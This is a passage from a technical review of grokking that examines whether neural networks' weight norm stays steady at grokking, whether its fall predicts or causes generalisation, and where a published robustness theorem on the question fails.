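| Test accuracy that counts as grokking, from 80% to 95% (modulus 59) | From 55.0 to 54.2 |
| Weight decay, from 3 to 1 to 0.3 | About 49, 55 and 63 |
| Modulus, from 29 to 97 | From 42 to 67 |

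Within one setup, the norm at grokking varies little. A tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time by a factor of seven but the norm by less than 1%. A plausible interpretation is that the norm has to reach a threshold before the network can generalise.

Another explanation is that the norm settles near the level where weight decay and the loss gradient balance, so a network that groks late in the descent, for whatever reason, will have a norm close to that level. The dependence on weight decay fits this explanation, since stronger decay lowers the balance point, and Truong and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with an equilibrium. Networks also grokked when Truong and colleagues clamped the norm at other values, so a network doesn't have to reach a norm of about 55 to grok, although undisturbed networks tend to be near it when they do.

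The steady value is also of limited use for forecasting, because an observer would need to know it from earlier runs with the same architecture, modulus and weight decay. The norm also changes slowly while test accuracy rises suddenly. It changes by only about 1.5% as accuracy goes from 80% to 95%, so a small error in the expected norm can mean a large error in the expected time.

The pattern weakens in other settings. Truong and colleagues trained a small transformer with LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Across training set sizes, the standard deviation of its total norm at grokking was 15–17% of the mean. LayerNorm cancels changes in the scale of the weights before it, so their norm can change without affecting the network's answers. For the norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm and does affect the logits, the standard deviation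 was only 3–5% of the mean. They also tested sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of a few relevant bits are on. There the norm at grokking barely changed with the learning rate, but it did change with the amount of training data.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* looks for a common value of the root mean square of the weights across different kinds of network. It follows six networks on addition modulo 97, with one random seed each. GELU and ReLU in the table are activation functions, which each unit applies to its input.

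| Network | Weight decay | Delay (steps) | Initial norm | Norm at grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, GELU, width 256 | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.372 | 0.0695 |
| MLP, GELU, width 512 | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.209 | 0.0236 |
| MLP, GELU, width 512 | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.209 | 0.0225 |
| MLP, ReLU, width 512 | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.209 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 1 | 58,000 | 0.126 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 5 | 12,000 | 0.120 | 0.0160 |

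The norm at grokking averages 0.0219 across the five networks of width 512, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The paper interprets this as a threshold that depends on width but not on architecture, activation function or optimiser. But the highest of the five values is 59% above the lowest, and both come from the transformer, trained with different weight decay settings. Stronger weight decay gave a lower norm at grokking, as in the experiments of Truong and colleagues.

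The paper concludes that the activation function changes how quickly the norm reaches the threshold, but not the threshold itself. It compares a ReLU network and a GELU network that grokked at nearly the same norm, 0.0219 and 0.0225, although the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. However, the GELU network had twice the weight decay. A GELU network with the same weight decay as the ReLU network took 54,000 steps, which reduces the ratio to about 3.3. It grokked at a norm of 0.0236, which is still close to the ReLU network's and supports the paper's general point. But with one seed per network, the size of the difference in speed is very uncertain. In another of the paper's experiments, five ReLU networks with the same settings as the ReLU network above had delays averaging 196,800 steps, with a standard deviation of about 90,000.

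### Does a faster fall mean earlier grokking?

The norm could still be a useful signal if the speed of its decline predicted how soon a network would grok. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* offers some evidence on this from MLPs trained on modular addition and division. In the 14 tracked runs with a real gap between memorisation and generalisation, the norm fell steadily during the gap. By generalisation it had fallen to a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation (interquartile range 0.31 to 0.54).

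The norm at memorisation did not predict the grokking time. Their rank correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two put the runs in the same order. With only 14 runs, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

The paper also reports that networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. It gives no correlation for this, and its appendix lists the same relationship as a prediction still to be tested, with an expected correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. The claim is plausible but so far has much less support than the 14 lower norms.

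There is also a risk of circularity. Suppose every network groks when its norm has fallen to 0.42 times its value at memorisation. The average rate of decline over the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, is then

$$\text{average rate} = \frac{\ln(1/0.42)}{T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}}} \approx \frac{0.87}{T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}}}.$$

The norm's average rate of decline between memorisation and grokking is its total fall divided by the delay, so for the same fall, a shorter delay gives a faster rate. The average also can't be calculated until the network has grokked, so a forecast would have to use the rate soon after memorisation. That forecast would need to be more accurate than one based on the training settings alone, because higher weight decay both speeds up the fall and shortens the delay. Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed would show whether the rate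 adds any information, because the settings would be the same in every run.

### What should count as coming first?

To say how far the norm leads the jump, one has to choose an event on each curve. For the norm, a simple choice is the first step after its peak at which it has fallen by some fraction q. The lead time is then

$$L(q) = T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{norm}}(q),$$

where T_norm(q) is that step. A positive L means that the norm leads, and a negative one means that it lags.

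The choice of q can reverse the answer. In a run with the median ratio from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the norm has fallen 58% from its value at memorisation by the time the network generalises. An alarm set for a 50% fall would go off before generalisation, and one set for 60% would go off after it or not at all. No single setting would suit every run, either. In about a quarter of the runs, the norm had fallen by 46% or less at generalisation, so the 50% alarm would come too late.

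For the transformer curve too, whether the norm falls before, with or after the drop in test loss depends on which point in the norm's decline is used. The norm starts to decline about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops. Its steep decline starts at about epoch 9,400, when the test loss drops, and ends about 4,600 epochs later.

This may explain why *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026), which proposes a different early-warning measure, seems to contradict the other measurements. It describes the weight norm as a signal that "consistently lags the transition", which would be true of when the norm settles at its low final value but not of when it starts to fall.

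The norm doesn't always settle, either. Truong (2026) followed networks long after they had grokked in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*. In some MLPs with a weight decay of 0.5, the norm roughly doubled well after grokking. In transformers with LayerNorm, it grew after grokking while their internal representations became simpler. The final value of the norm, and any lag measured from it, can therefore depend on when the experimenter stops training.

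Some definitions determine in advance whether a measure leads or lags grokking. Truong dates the simplification of the representation to the first step *after* grokking at which the measure comes within a set tolerance of its final level, so simplification can never come before grokking. The size of the lag also depends on the tolerance. Tightening it from 20% of the remaining fall to 5% raised the typical lag from 0.65 to 1.46 times the grokking time. Leads or lags for the norm can be compared across papers only if each paper states its definition and tolerance.

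The time axis can mislead as well. Plots of grokking often use a logarithmic axis, on which each factor of ten takes up the same width, because the delay can be many times longer than memorisation. Suppose weight decay alone shrinks the norm by 0.1% per step from the start, so that

$$\|W_t\| = w_0 e^{-0.001t}.$$

On an ordinary axis this curve is steepest at step 0. On a logarithmic axis its slope is

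$$\frac{d\|W_t\|}{d\ln t} = -0.001\,t\,w_0 e^{-0.001t},$$

which is steepest at step 1,000. The plot shows a nearly flat line and then a sharp drop, even though the norm shrinks by the same percentage at every step. A reader who dates the fall by eye will put its start hundreds of steps too late, and may see a sudden event where there is none.

All six norm curves in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* fall rapidly from their initial values towards a low plateau, and the networks grok near the bottom. The fall begins at the first step, so it comes before everything else in the run, including memorisation. By the simplest definition, the ReLU network's norm starts to fall about 180,000 steps before test accuracy jumps. This lead can't be used to predict when the network will grok, because a network that never groks could show the same early fall.

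That experiment recorded the norm only every 2,000 steps, so it could also have missed an early rise. A peak at step 340, like the one Truong and colleagues observed, would fall between the first two records.

### When does test accuracy rise?

The grokking time also depends on the accuracy threshold used to define it. Truong and colleagues use 90% test accuracy, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* uses 95%, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* uses 99%. The choice makes little difference to the recorded norm in networks whose accuracy rises abruptly, as the check between 80% and 95% showed, but it can affect which runs count as grokking. In the large sweep for *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, 301 runs reached 85% test accuracy but only 287 reached 99%.

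A high accuracy threshold can also mark the end of the rise rather than its beginning. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* first describes a run in which test accuracy stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps, then jumped, passing 99% at step 33,000 and levelling off at about 99.35%. Random guessing among the 97 possible answers would be right only about 1% of the time, although the paper calls 20% near chance. The network had therefore begun to generalise slightly, long before its recorded grokking time. Testing whether the norm fell before accuracy started to rise would require the time of that first improvement.

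Accuracy can also cross a threshold and fall back. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires at least 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row because accuracy can swing rapidly at high learning rates. It also requires the signal it studies to exceed a minimum level, so that noise early in training doesn't count as a warning. A rule for deciding when the norm starts to fall would need a similar safeguard against small dips near the peak.

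These details matter less when the gap is thousands of steps. For the transformer and the MLPs of Truong and colleagues, the norm would start to fall before test accuracy jumps under any reasonable accuracy threshold. The details matter much more for the claim that the norm falls fastest when accuracy jumps, because a difference of a few hundred steps could change which comes first.

### The runs that did not grok

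Nearly all of these curves come from networks that grokked. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* tracked 20 networks, none of them from the 59 of its 356 completed runs that did not reach the test threshold. The norm experiment in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* also leaves out that paper's transformers with a weight decay of 0.01 and MLPs with a weight decay of 0.00001, which memorised their training data but did not grok within 400,000 steps.

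This gap matters most when the norm is used to predict grokking. If the norm also fell in the failed runs, someone who expected grokking after every fall would often be wrong. If it stayed high in those runs, a fall would be more informative than we could conclude from the start times alone.

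## Does the robustness theorem prove that a falling norm is sufficient?

A proof would make up for the missing failed runs, because a theorem covers every network that meets its conditions. Tan and Huang offer a proof of their claim that a falling norm is sufficient. They argue that a smaller weight norm makes a network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, so the network gives correct answers on test examples close to its training examples.

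The theorem doesn't support the claim that a falling norm is sufficient. It concerns the norm multiplied by the sharpness, not the norm alone. It also doesn't cover test examples that have no close neighbour in the training set, which on modular addition means all of them.

### From weights to inputs

The theorem applies to networks trained with squared error. The target for each example is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. At an interpolating solution W\*, the network outputs exactly these vectors on all n training examples. Tan and Huang first prove a lemma about such solutions:

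$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x f(x_i,W^*)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W^*\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,S(W^*).$$

The left side is the average squared sensitivity, where sensitivity is how fast the outputs change with the input. S is the sharpness, the trace of the Hessian of the training loss.

The lemma adapts a result by Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. A small change in x and a small change in W₁ both affect the output only through the product W₁x. If J is the rate at which the output responds to that product, then

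$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \|W_1\|\,\|J\|, \qquad \|\nabla_{W_1} f\| = \|J\|\,\|x\|.$$

A network that barely responds to changes in its first-layer weights therefore barely responds to changes in its input, unless W₁ is large or x is small. At an interpolating solution under squared error, the sharpness equals the average squared response of the output to all the weights. Combining these facts gives the lemma.

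Ma and Ying's inequality needs only the norm of the first layer. Tan and Huang replace it with the norm of the whole network, which is at least as large, so the inequality still holds but is looser. The total norm can fall because later layers shrink while the first layer stays unchanged. Even the tighter version is a rough guide. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that the factor multiplying sharpness varies so much that the whole bound can correlate positively or negatively with sharpness, depending on the experiment.

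### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem defines a radius around each training example:

$$\epsilon(W^*) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1}{2\left(\sqrt{\dfrac{n\,\|W^*\|^2 S(W^*)}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}} + L\right)}\right\}.$$

L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how quickly the sensitivity changes from one input to another. If a fraction δ of the test examples lie within this radius of some training example, then by the theorem, test accuracy is at least δ. A smaller product of squared norm and sharpness gives a larger radius, which can include more test examples.

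The proof compares a test example x′ with a training example x at a distance of at most ε:

1. The outputs at x and x′ differ by at most the distance between them times the highest sensitivity along the way.
2. That sensitivity is at most the sensitivity at x plus L times the distance. The distance is at most 1, so the extra amount is at most L. This is why the formula caps the radius at 1.
3. The lemma limits only the average squared sensitivity, and one training example could account for the entire sum. The squared sensitivity at x can therefore be up to n times the average, which puts n in the formula.
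4. Multiplying the radius by this limit on sensitivity gives at most 1/2, so the two outputs differ by at most 1/2.
5. At x the correct output is 1 and the others are 0. A total change of 1/2 is too small for another output to overtake, so the network gives x′ the same answer as x.

Tan and Huang then count x′ as correctly classified, which is right only if x and x′ have the same correct answer. Neither the theorem nor the proof includes this condition, and without it the theorem is false, because the same five steps show that a test example close to a training example with a different answer will be misclassified. The condition is reasonable for images, since a slightly altered image of a 7 still shows a 7.

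Another problem is that the Lipschitz assumption fails for the ReLU networks in Tan and Huang's experiments, because the sensitivity jumps at every kink and no finite L exists. Even for a smooth network, L depends on the weights, so it can change during training. If L rises as the norm falls, the radius may not grow.

Exact interpolation is a milder problem. Chen and colleagues note that training never quite reaches it in practice, but that the sharpness formula is a good approximation once the training loss is small enough.

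A corollary replaces the L2 norm with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Tan and Huang interpret it as showing that a decline in the L1 norm also leads to grokking. The proof uses only the fact that the L1 norm is never smaller than the L2 norm. The radius in the corollary is therefore never larger than the radius in the theorem, and the corollary requires all of the theorem's conditions.

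### Sharpness can cancel the fall

The norm appears in the formula only as part of the product ‖W‖²S. If the norm halves while the sharpness quadruples, the radius doesn't change.

Tan and Huang measured sharpness in one MNIST run and one modular addition run, and it fell throughout training in both. They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to the training inputs and measured how much the outputs moved. For small noise, this perturbation error is roughly the noise variance times the sum of the squared sensitivities, so measuring it tests the left side of the lemma quite directly. The error fell after training accuracy reached 100%. In these two runs, rising sharpness did not cancel the fall in the norm.

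However, they trained the modular addition network with cross-entropy, whereas the lemma holds for squared error. Chen and colleagues warn that sharpness is unreliable under cross-entropy, because a network with large weights and a very low loss can look flat while generalising poorly.

A small model shows that cancellation is possible. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, considers inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1, where the correct output is the product of the first two. A memorising network for this task has one ReLU unit per training example, which responds to that example alone. A scale r multiplies each unit's incoming weights and bias, and divides its outgoing weight. Changing r therefore leaves the network's outputs exactly as they were, but it does change the norm and the sharpness:

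$$\|W\|^2 = n\left[(d + (d-1)^2)\,r^2 + \frac{1}{r^2}\right], \qquad S = r^2 + \frac{d+1}{r^2}.$$

With d = 10, reducing r from 1 to 0.5 lowers the norm by 46%. The sharpness rises from 12 to about 44, and the product rises by 7%. The network outputs zero on every example outside its training set before and after the change.

Harwani also builds a generalising network for the same task, with four units in its simplest form. At the same r it has the same sharpness as the memorising network, but on a large enough training set it has a smaller norm. With d = 10, r = 1 and 100 training examples, its norm is 4, against about 96 for the memorising network. Moving from the memorising network to the generalising one would therefore lower the norm and fix the predictions. But the theorem can't establish this improvement, because distinct inputs in this task are at least 2 apart and the radius never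 exceeds 1. The minimum accuracy it guarantees is 0%, even though the generalising network is right on every input.

In trained transformers, sharpness and generalisation can even point in opposite directions. Harwani compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights and so favours flat solutions. These are the results for one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with five runs per row and SAM at its strongest setting:

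| Training | Runs that grokked | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Squared norm × curvature, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither weight decay nor SAM | 0 | 0.0021 | 48 |
| Weight decay | 5 | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM | 0 | 0.000013 | 0.11 |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 | 66 | 14,300 |

The last column has the same form as the theorem's product, but covers only one layer. The networks with the smallest product never generalised, and those with the largest always did. These networks were trained with cross-entropy, and Harwani notes that the product can then change when a network becomes more confident in the same answers. The table therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that a small product of this kind is a poor guide to generalisation on the task that grokking researchers use most.

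Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tracked relative flatness during training, a related measure that also combines a layer's weights with the curvature of the loss. In two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic, it stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply only at about the time test accuracy rose. If the theorem's product behaved the same way, it would give no early warning, although the norm itself starts to fall much sooner.

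### The radius has a low ceiling

A falling norm can't enlarge the radius indefinitely, because the network still has to fit its training data. In a network with a linear last layer, scaling that layer's weights by 1% scales the output by 1%. On training examples the output has length 1, so it must respond to the weights at a rate of at least 1/‖W‖. Squaring this rate and averaging over the examples gives

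$$S(W^*) \ge \frac{1}{\|W^*\|^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|W^*\|^2 S(W^*) \ge 1.$$

The smaller the norm, the higher the minimum possible sharpness. Substituting the smallest possible product into the formula for the radius gives

$$\epsilon(W^*) \le \frac{\min_i\|x_i\|}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

For the MNIST experiments, with 1,000 training images, the radius is at most 1/63 of the length of the shortest training image, treating each image as a vector of pixel values. Two separately written digits are hardly ever that similar, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about test accuracy on MNIST, however far the norm falls. A sharper argument might guarantee more, since the factor √n comes from allowing a single example to account for all the sensitivity.

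### No neighbours in modular addition

The modular addition network receives a and b as one-hot vectors with 113 entries each. Changing one number moves a 1 to another position, which puts the new pair at a distance of √2 from the old one. Changing both puts it at a distance of 2. The radius is at most 1, so no test pair is within that distance of any training pair. The fraction δ is therefore zero, and the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 0% at every norm.

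Removing the cap wouldn't help. With 3,830 training pairs, the ceiling derived above is only about 0.01. The pairs at distance √2 also have the wrong answers, because changing just one number always changes the sum. A network that gave a test pair its nearest neighbour's answer would be wrong whenever that neighbour was √2 away.

Distance can also be measured between learned embeddings, the vectors that the transformer assigns to the numbers. Distances are then no longer fixed at √2, and some test pairs could lie within the radius. But shrinking all the embeddings doesn't by itself bring more pairs inside, because the radius shrinks along with the shortest input.

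The answers still don't match, either. Write E(a) for the embedding of a, and suppose that (a′, b′) has the same sum as (a, b). The squared distance between these pairs is

$$\|E(a)-E(a')\|^2 + \|E(b)-E(b')\|^2.$$

The pair (a′, b) differs from (a, b) only in the first term, and (a, b′) only in the second. Both have a different sum from (a, b), yet in any embedding, however well trained, both are at least as close to (a, b) as (a′, b′) is. When the training set contains 30% of all pairs, it includes at least one of these two wrong neighbours about half the time.

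Some encodings do make a difference. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, add the two one-hot vectors, so (a, b) and (b, a) become the same input. If the training set were a random 30% of ordered pairs, about 30% of test pairs would have their mirror image in it, at distance zero and with the same answer. The theorem would therefore guarantee roughly 30% accuracy at any norm, and a falling norm would add nothing to that guarantee.

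Deeper in the network, pairs with the same sum can lie close together, as one would expect if the network has learned to add by rotation. But such a network has already learned addition, which is what the theorem was supposed to explain. Han and colleagues' theory explicitly requires nearby points in the network's feature space to have the same label, and the training features to be representative of the whole data distribution. In their experiments, representativeness improved only as generalisation began.

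A norm-based guarantee can work for modular addition if it doesn't rely on neighbours. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) study two-layer networks that take one-hot vectors for a, b and c, and indicate whether a + b leaves remainder c when divided by p. They prove that any sufficiently wide network with zero training loss generalises if its ℓ∞ norm, the size of its largest weight, is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The theorem requires the number of training examples to grow somewhat faster than p², out of p³ possible triples. It shows that a norm close to its minimum is sufficient under these conditions, but doesn't show that a falling norm is.

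Their version for ordinary classification, like the guarantee that Huang and Li prove for very wide networks, uses the margin relative to the size of the weights. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers. Shrinking every weight of a simple ReLU network by the same factor lowers both the norm and the margin, so it doesn't strengthen this kind of guarantee.

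### The predicted jump is a fit

A lower bound on accuracy doesn't explain why accuracy rises suddenly, so Tan and Huang add a corollary that predicts a curve. They assume that all inputs have length 1 and that the product changes with the training step t as

$$\|W^*\|^2S(W^*) = \frac{\max\{a - b\log_{10}t,\;0\}^2}{4n}.$$

The theorem's radius then becomes

$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{2L + \max\{a - b\log_{10}t,\;0\}}.$$

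They also assume that the distance from a test example to the nearest training example follows a normal distribution with its negative half folded over. With a = 1925, b = 500, L = 1/2 and a variance of 1/100, the predicted accuracy closely matches the real curve for modular addition. These are the values behind it, with the product worked out for 3,830 training pairs:

| Step | Assumed product | Radius | Predicted accuracy |
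|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.8 | 0.002 | 2% |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 6% |
| 4,900 | 0.42 | 0.012 | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.08 | 0.027 | 21% |
| 6,640 | 0.013 | 0.067 | 50% |
| 6,920 | 0.0016 | 0.17 | 91% |
| 7,080 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Accuracy rises from 10% near step 4,900 to 90% near step 6,900, which looks like grokking. But Tan and Huang did not get these constants from the norm, the sharpness or the distances in their experiment. The ratio a/b determines when the jump happens, and b, L and the variance determine how steep it is. Raising a by 4%, to 2000, would make the whole jump happen about 41% later. With four adjustable constants and a freely chosen shape for both curves, a good match is easy to get. To test the theory, one would insert the measured norm and sharpness at each step, along with the real distances, and check whether the predicted jump happened when the observed one did.

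The assumptions also conflict with the experiment they describe. The real distances are all √2 or more, but the assumed distribution puts nearly all of them below 0.3. The assumed product is also impossible for most of the predicted jump in accuracy. In an interpolating network with a linear last layer, the product can't be less than 1, yet the assumed product drops below 1 at about step 4,000, when the predicted accuracy is only 6%, and almost all of the jump comes later. By step 7,080 the assumed product is zero, which would require a network with no weights or one whose outputs don't depend on its weights.

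### Training with noise

Tan and Huang also tested the idea behind the theorem by making a network more robust directly. They added Gaussian noise to the training inputs, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \max\{\lambda_1(1-\text{training accuracy}),\;\lambda_2\},$$

so the noise weakened as the network learned its training data but never stopped. On MNIST they set λ₁ to 0.06 and λ₂ to 0.03. For modular addition they added the noise to the embeddings and used 0.5 and 0.4. Networks generalised sooner on both tasks. *GrokAlign*, a later method from *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), penalises the network's input sensitivity directly instead of adding noise.

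This is better evidence about robustness than the theorem is, because it comes from an intervention. But the intervention changes the inputs, not the norm, so it doesn't show that a falling norm would have the same effect. Tan and Huang also offer a different explanation for the result on modular addition. In ordinary training, the network did not reliably give a + b and b + a the same answer, even on training pairs, until it grokked. With noise, the two answers matched reliably as soon as training accuracy reached 100%. When they replaced the noise with a penalty on differences between the outputs for a + b and b + a, the network generalised even sooner. Noise may therefore help by teaching the network this symmetry of addition rather than by widening a safe region around each training pair.

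Robustness also does not always come before generalisation. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) describes networks that become robust to adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, long after they have fitted their training data or generalised. In one experiment, accuracy on such examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps and had nearly reached ordinary test accuracy by step 200,000.

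### Where the theorem does work

Once the missing condition on labels is added, the theorem gives a valid guarantee for smooth interpolating networks whose test examples lie very close to training examples. One example is a linear network with five inputs and four outputs. Its four training examples have different labels, and each has a 1 in one of the first four inputs and zeros elsewhere. The fifth input is always zero in training, so only weight decay changes its weights. If those weights start large enough to give the network a total norm of 6, the norm falls towards 2 as they decay, while the sharpness stays at 4 and the radius grows from about 0.02 to about 0.06. If every test example lies 0.05 from a training example with the same label, the guaranteed accuracy rises from 0% to 100% as the norm falls past 2.5.

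However, the network's actual accuracy on those test examples is 100% throughout. Even at a norm of 6, a change of 0.05 in the input moves the output by at most 0.3, too little to change the answer. As the norm falls, the guarantee improves as the theorem predicts, but the network doesn't grok. The theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy at a given moment, so a rise in that bound doesn't imply that accuracy was low before.

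Tan and Huang inferred the other half of the claim, that a falling norm is *not necessary*, from their plots of the norm and test accuracy. They then wrote that they could prove both halves, but none of their results addresses necessity, and the norm falls in both runs they plotted.

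## Can the norm fall without generalisation following?

The norm can fall without generalisation following, and in some cases further training would not change that. The network may have so little data that its smallest-norm solution does not generalise, or so much weight decay that it stops fitting its training examples. In one simple model, training under weight decay destroys generalisation the network already had.

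### Too little data

In the toy addition model from *Omnigrok*, the network generalises by moving along the edge of the region where it can fit its training data. Liu and colleagues found that this edge leads to the generalising solution with 45 or 55 training examples, by a shorter path with 55, but not with 25 or 35. They conclude that with 25 or 35 examples the network would not generalise however long it trained. They inferred this from a map of the training loss rather than from very long runs, so it depends on the toy model's simplifications.

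Real networks show a similar limit. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), models learning modular addition memorised their training data within 500 steps, but those trained on less than a critical amount of data did not generalise. At the critical size, models generalised at around step 3,500, and with plenty of data they generalised almost as soon as they had memorised.

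The time to generalise grows steeply as the training set shrinks, so it is hard to say exactly how much data is too little. Liu and colleagues trained norm-clamped transformers on addition modulo 113 and put the critical training-set size at about 25% of all pairs, or roughly 3,200. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the same task with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and some generalised fully, in many cases after millions of epochs at middling accuracy. Some reported failures are therefore probably unfinished runs. A failed run is strong evidence against sufficiency only if there is reason to think more training wouldn't have helped.

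On Varma and colleagues' account, the norm can fall without generalisation following when the training set is below the critical size, because memorising then takes less norm than generalising. Random labels are the extreme case. They leave no rule to learn, so test accuracy can't rise above chance, but weight decay will still shrink a network that starts with enlarged weights.

### When the smallest-norm solution is wrong

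Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, plot the norm in a case where the model never generalises and prove why it fails. The task is to recover a list of n numbers, most of them zero, from N measurements, each a weighted sum of those numbers. The model has one weight per number. The weights started with a norm of 10, and the weight decay was 0.00001. As the norm fell, the error in the recovered list dropped abruptly, much as in grokking, but the model never arrived at the right list. The paper calls this "grokking without understanding".

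The proof divides the true list a\* into a part that the measurements can detect and a part that they can't. Fitting the measurements determines only the first part. Weight decay shrinks whatever the model holds in the second part towards zero, so the solution â that it approaches satisfies

$$\|\hat{a} - a^*\|^2 \ge \|(I - P)\,a^*\|^2,$$

where P keeps only the detectable part. With 30 random measurements of 100 numbers, the undetectable part makes up 70% of the squared length of a\* on average. The error is then about 84% of the length of a\*. A model that answered zero for every number would have an error of 100%, so the falling norm can produce a sharp improvement and still leave the model hardly better than that.

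The measurements contain enough information to recover the true list. Notsawo and colleagues recovered a list of 100 numbers, five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the L1 norm. That penalty favours solutions with few nonzero weights, like the true list. Weight decay shrinks all the weights but leaves most of them nonzero.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* gives an example in which test accuracy falls. It uses a simple two-layer network whose output is

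$$f(x) = \sum_k (u_k^2 - v_k^2)\,x_k,$$

with large initial weights and small weight decay. Early in training, this network settles on a classifier that spreads its reliance over many inputs. Later, weight decay moves it to one that relies on few. When the correct rule used only 3 of 100,000 inputs, the network grokked. When the correct rule used many inputs and a wide gap separated the two classes, the network reached 100% test accuracy early, from 32 training examples. After much longer training, its accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes. The paper calls this "misgrokking".

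According to the paper's theory, the weights shrink for a long time before either transition, while their direction stays almost unchanged. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the network's answers. So most of the relative fall in the norm comes before test accuracy moves, and someone watching only the norm could not tell whether accuracy was about to rise or fall.

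### Too much weight decay

Excessive weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, where the network gives the same output for every input. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* shows this effect in two-layer ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 97, whose training accuracy eventually collapsed when weight decay exceeded a fairly small value.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* measured the range that works, also on addition modulo 97. It trained three networks at each setting for up to 400,000 steps:

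| Network | Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.00001 | 0 | – (memorised only) |
| MLP | 0.00005 | 1 | 388,000 |
| MLP | 0.0001 | 3 | 220,000 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 3 | 45,333 |
| MLP | 0.001 | 3 | 25,333 |
| MLP | 0.002 | 0 | – (did not memorise) |
| MLP | 0.005 | 0 | – (did not memorise) |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 | – (no grokking) |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 | 202,667 |
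| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 | 35,333 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 | 65,333 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 | 24,000 |

The MLP grokked reliably between 0.0001 and 0.001, and fastest at 0.001. At 0.002, it did not reach 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. The transformer still grokked at the highest setting in the sweep, so its upper limit is unknown. The MLP and transformer values aren't comparable, because the MLPs used gradient descent with momentum and the transformers used AdamW.

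A toy model shows why the limit can be so abrupt. Take a chain of four equal weights u whose output is u⁴ and should be 1. Adding the usual weight decay penalty to half the squared error gives a nonzero resting point only where

$$\lambda = u^2(1 - u^4).$$

The right side peaks at about 0.385, when the output is 1/3, so the output drops from 1/3 to zero as λ passes 0.385. With two weights in the chain, the output shrinks smoothly and reaches zero only at λ = 1. A deeper network may therefore lose its fit at a lower weight decay, and more suddenly.

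This may help explain another result in the same study. With a weight decay of 0.002 and a lower learning rate, four of five two-layer GELU networks grokked, but none of the five four-layer ones did. The paper first suggests that the four-layer networks were stuck in a memorising solution, but it lists no memorisation times for them and later says that a GELU network with the same settings could not memorise at all. Two of five ReLU networks with those settings did grok. How much weight decay is too much therefore depends on depth and activation function as well as the task.

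Networks that never memorise their training data can't grok by definition, so they count only against the broad claim that a lower norm always helps. The proper counterexamples are networks that fit their data and then lose the fit, because their norm falls after memorisation and no generalisation follows. Truong and colleagues saw a related failure when they clamped a small-modulus network's norm too low.

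### Similar norms, different outcomes

Even when networks generalise, the norm may be a poor guide to when. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers on either 5,000 or 7,000 MNIST images, with initial weights eight times the standard size. With 5,000 images, test accuracy rose late, and later still in deeper networks. With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network generalised without a notable delay, while the 8- and 12-layer networks improved in two stages. Yet at every depth, the norm curves for the two training sets largely overlapped and fell smoothly, with no visible sign of these transitions.

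The enlarged initial weights probably explain much of the overlap. Most of the norm in such a network is left over from initialisation, and weight decay removes it at about the same rate whatever the training data. A change in the weights that matter for the task would barely affect the total. The norm could be more informative on modular addition, where networks grok without enlarged weights.

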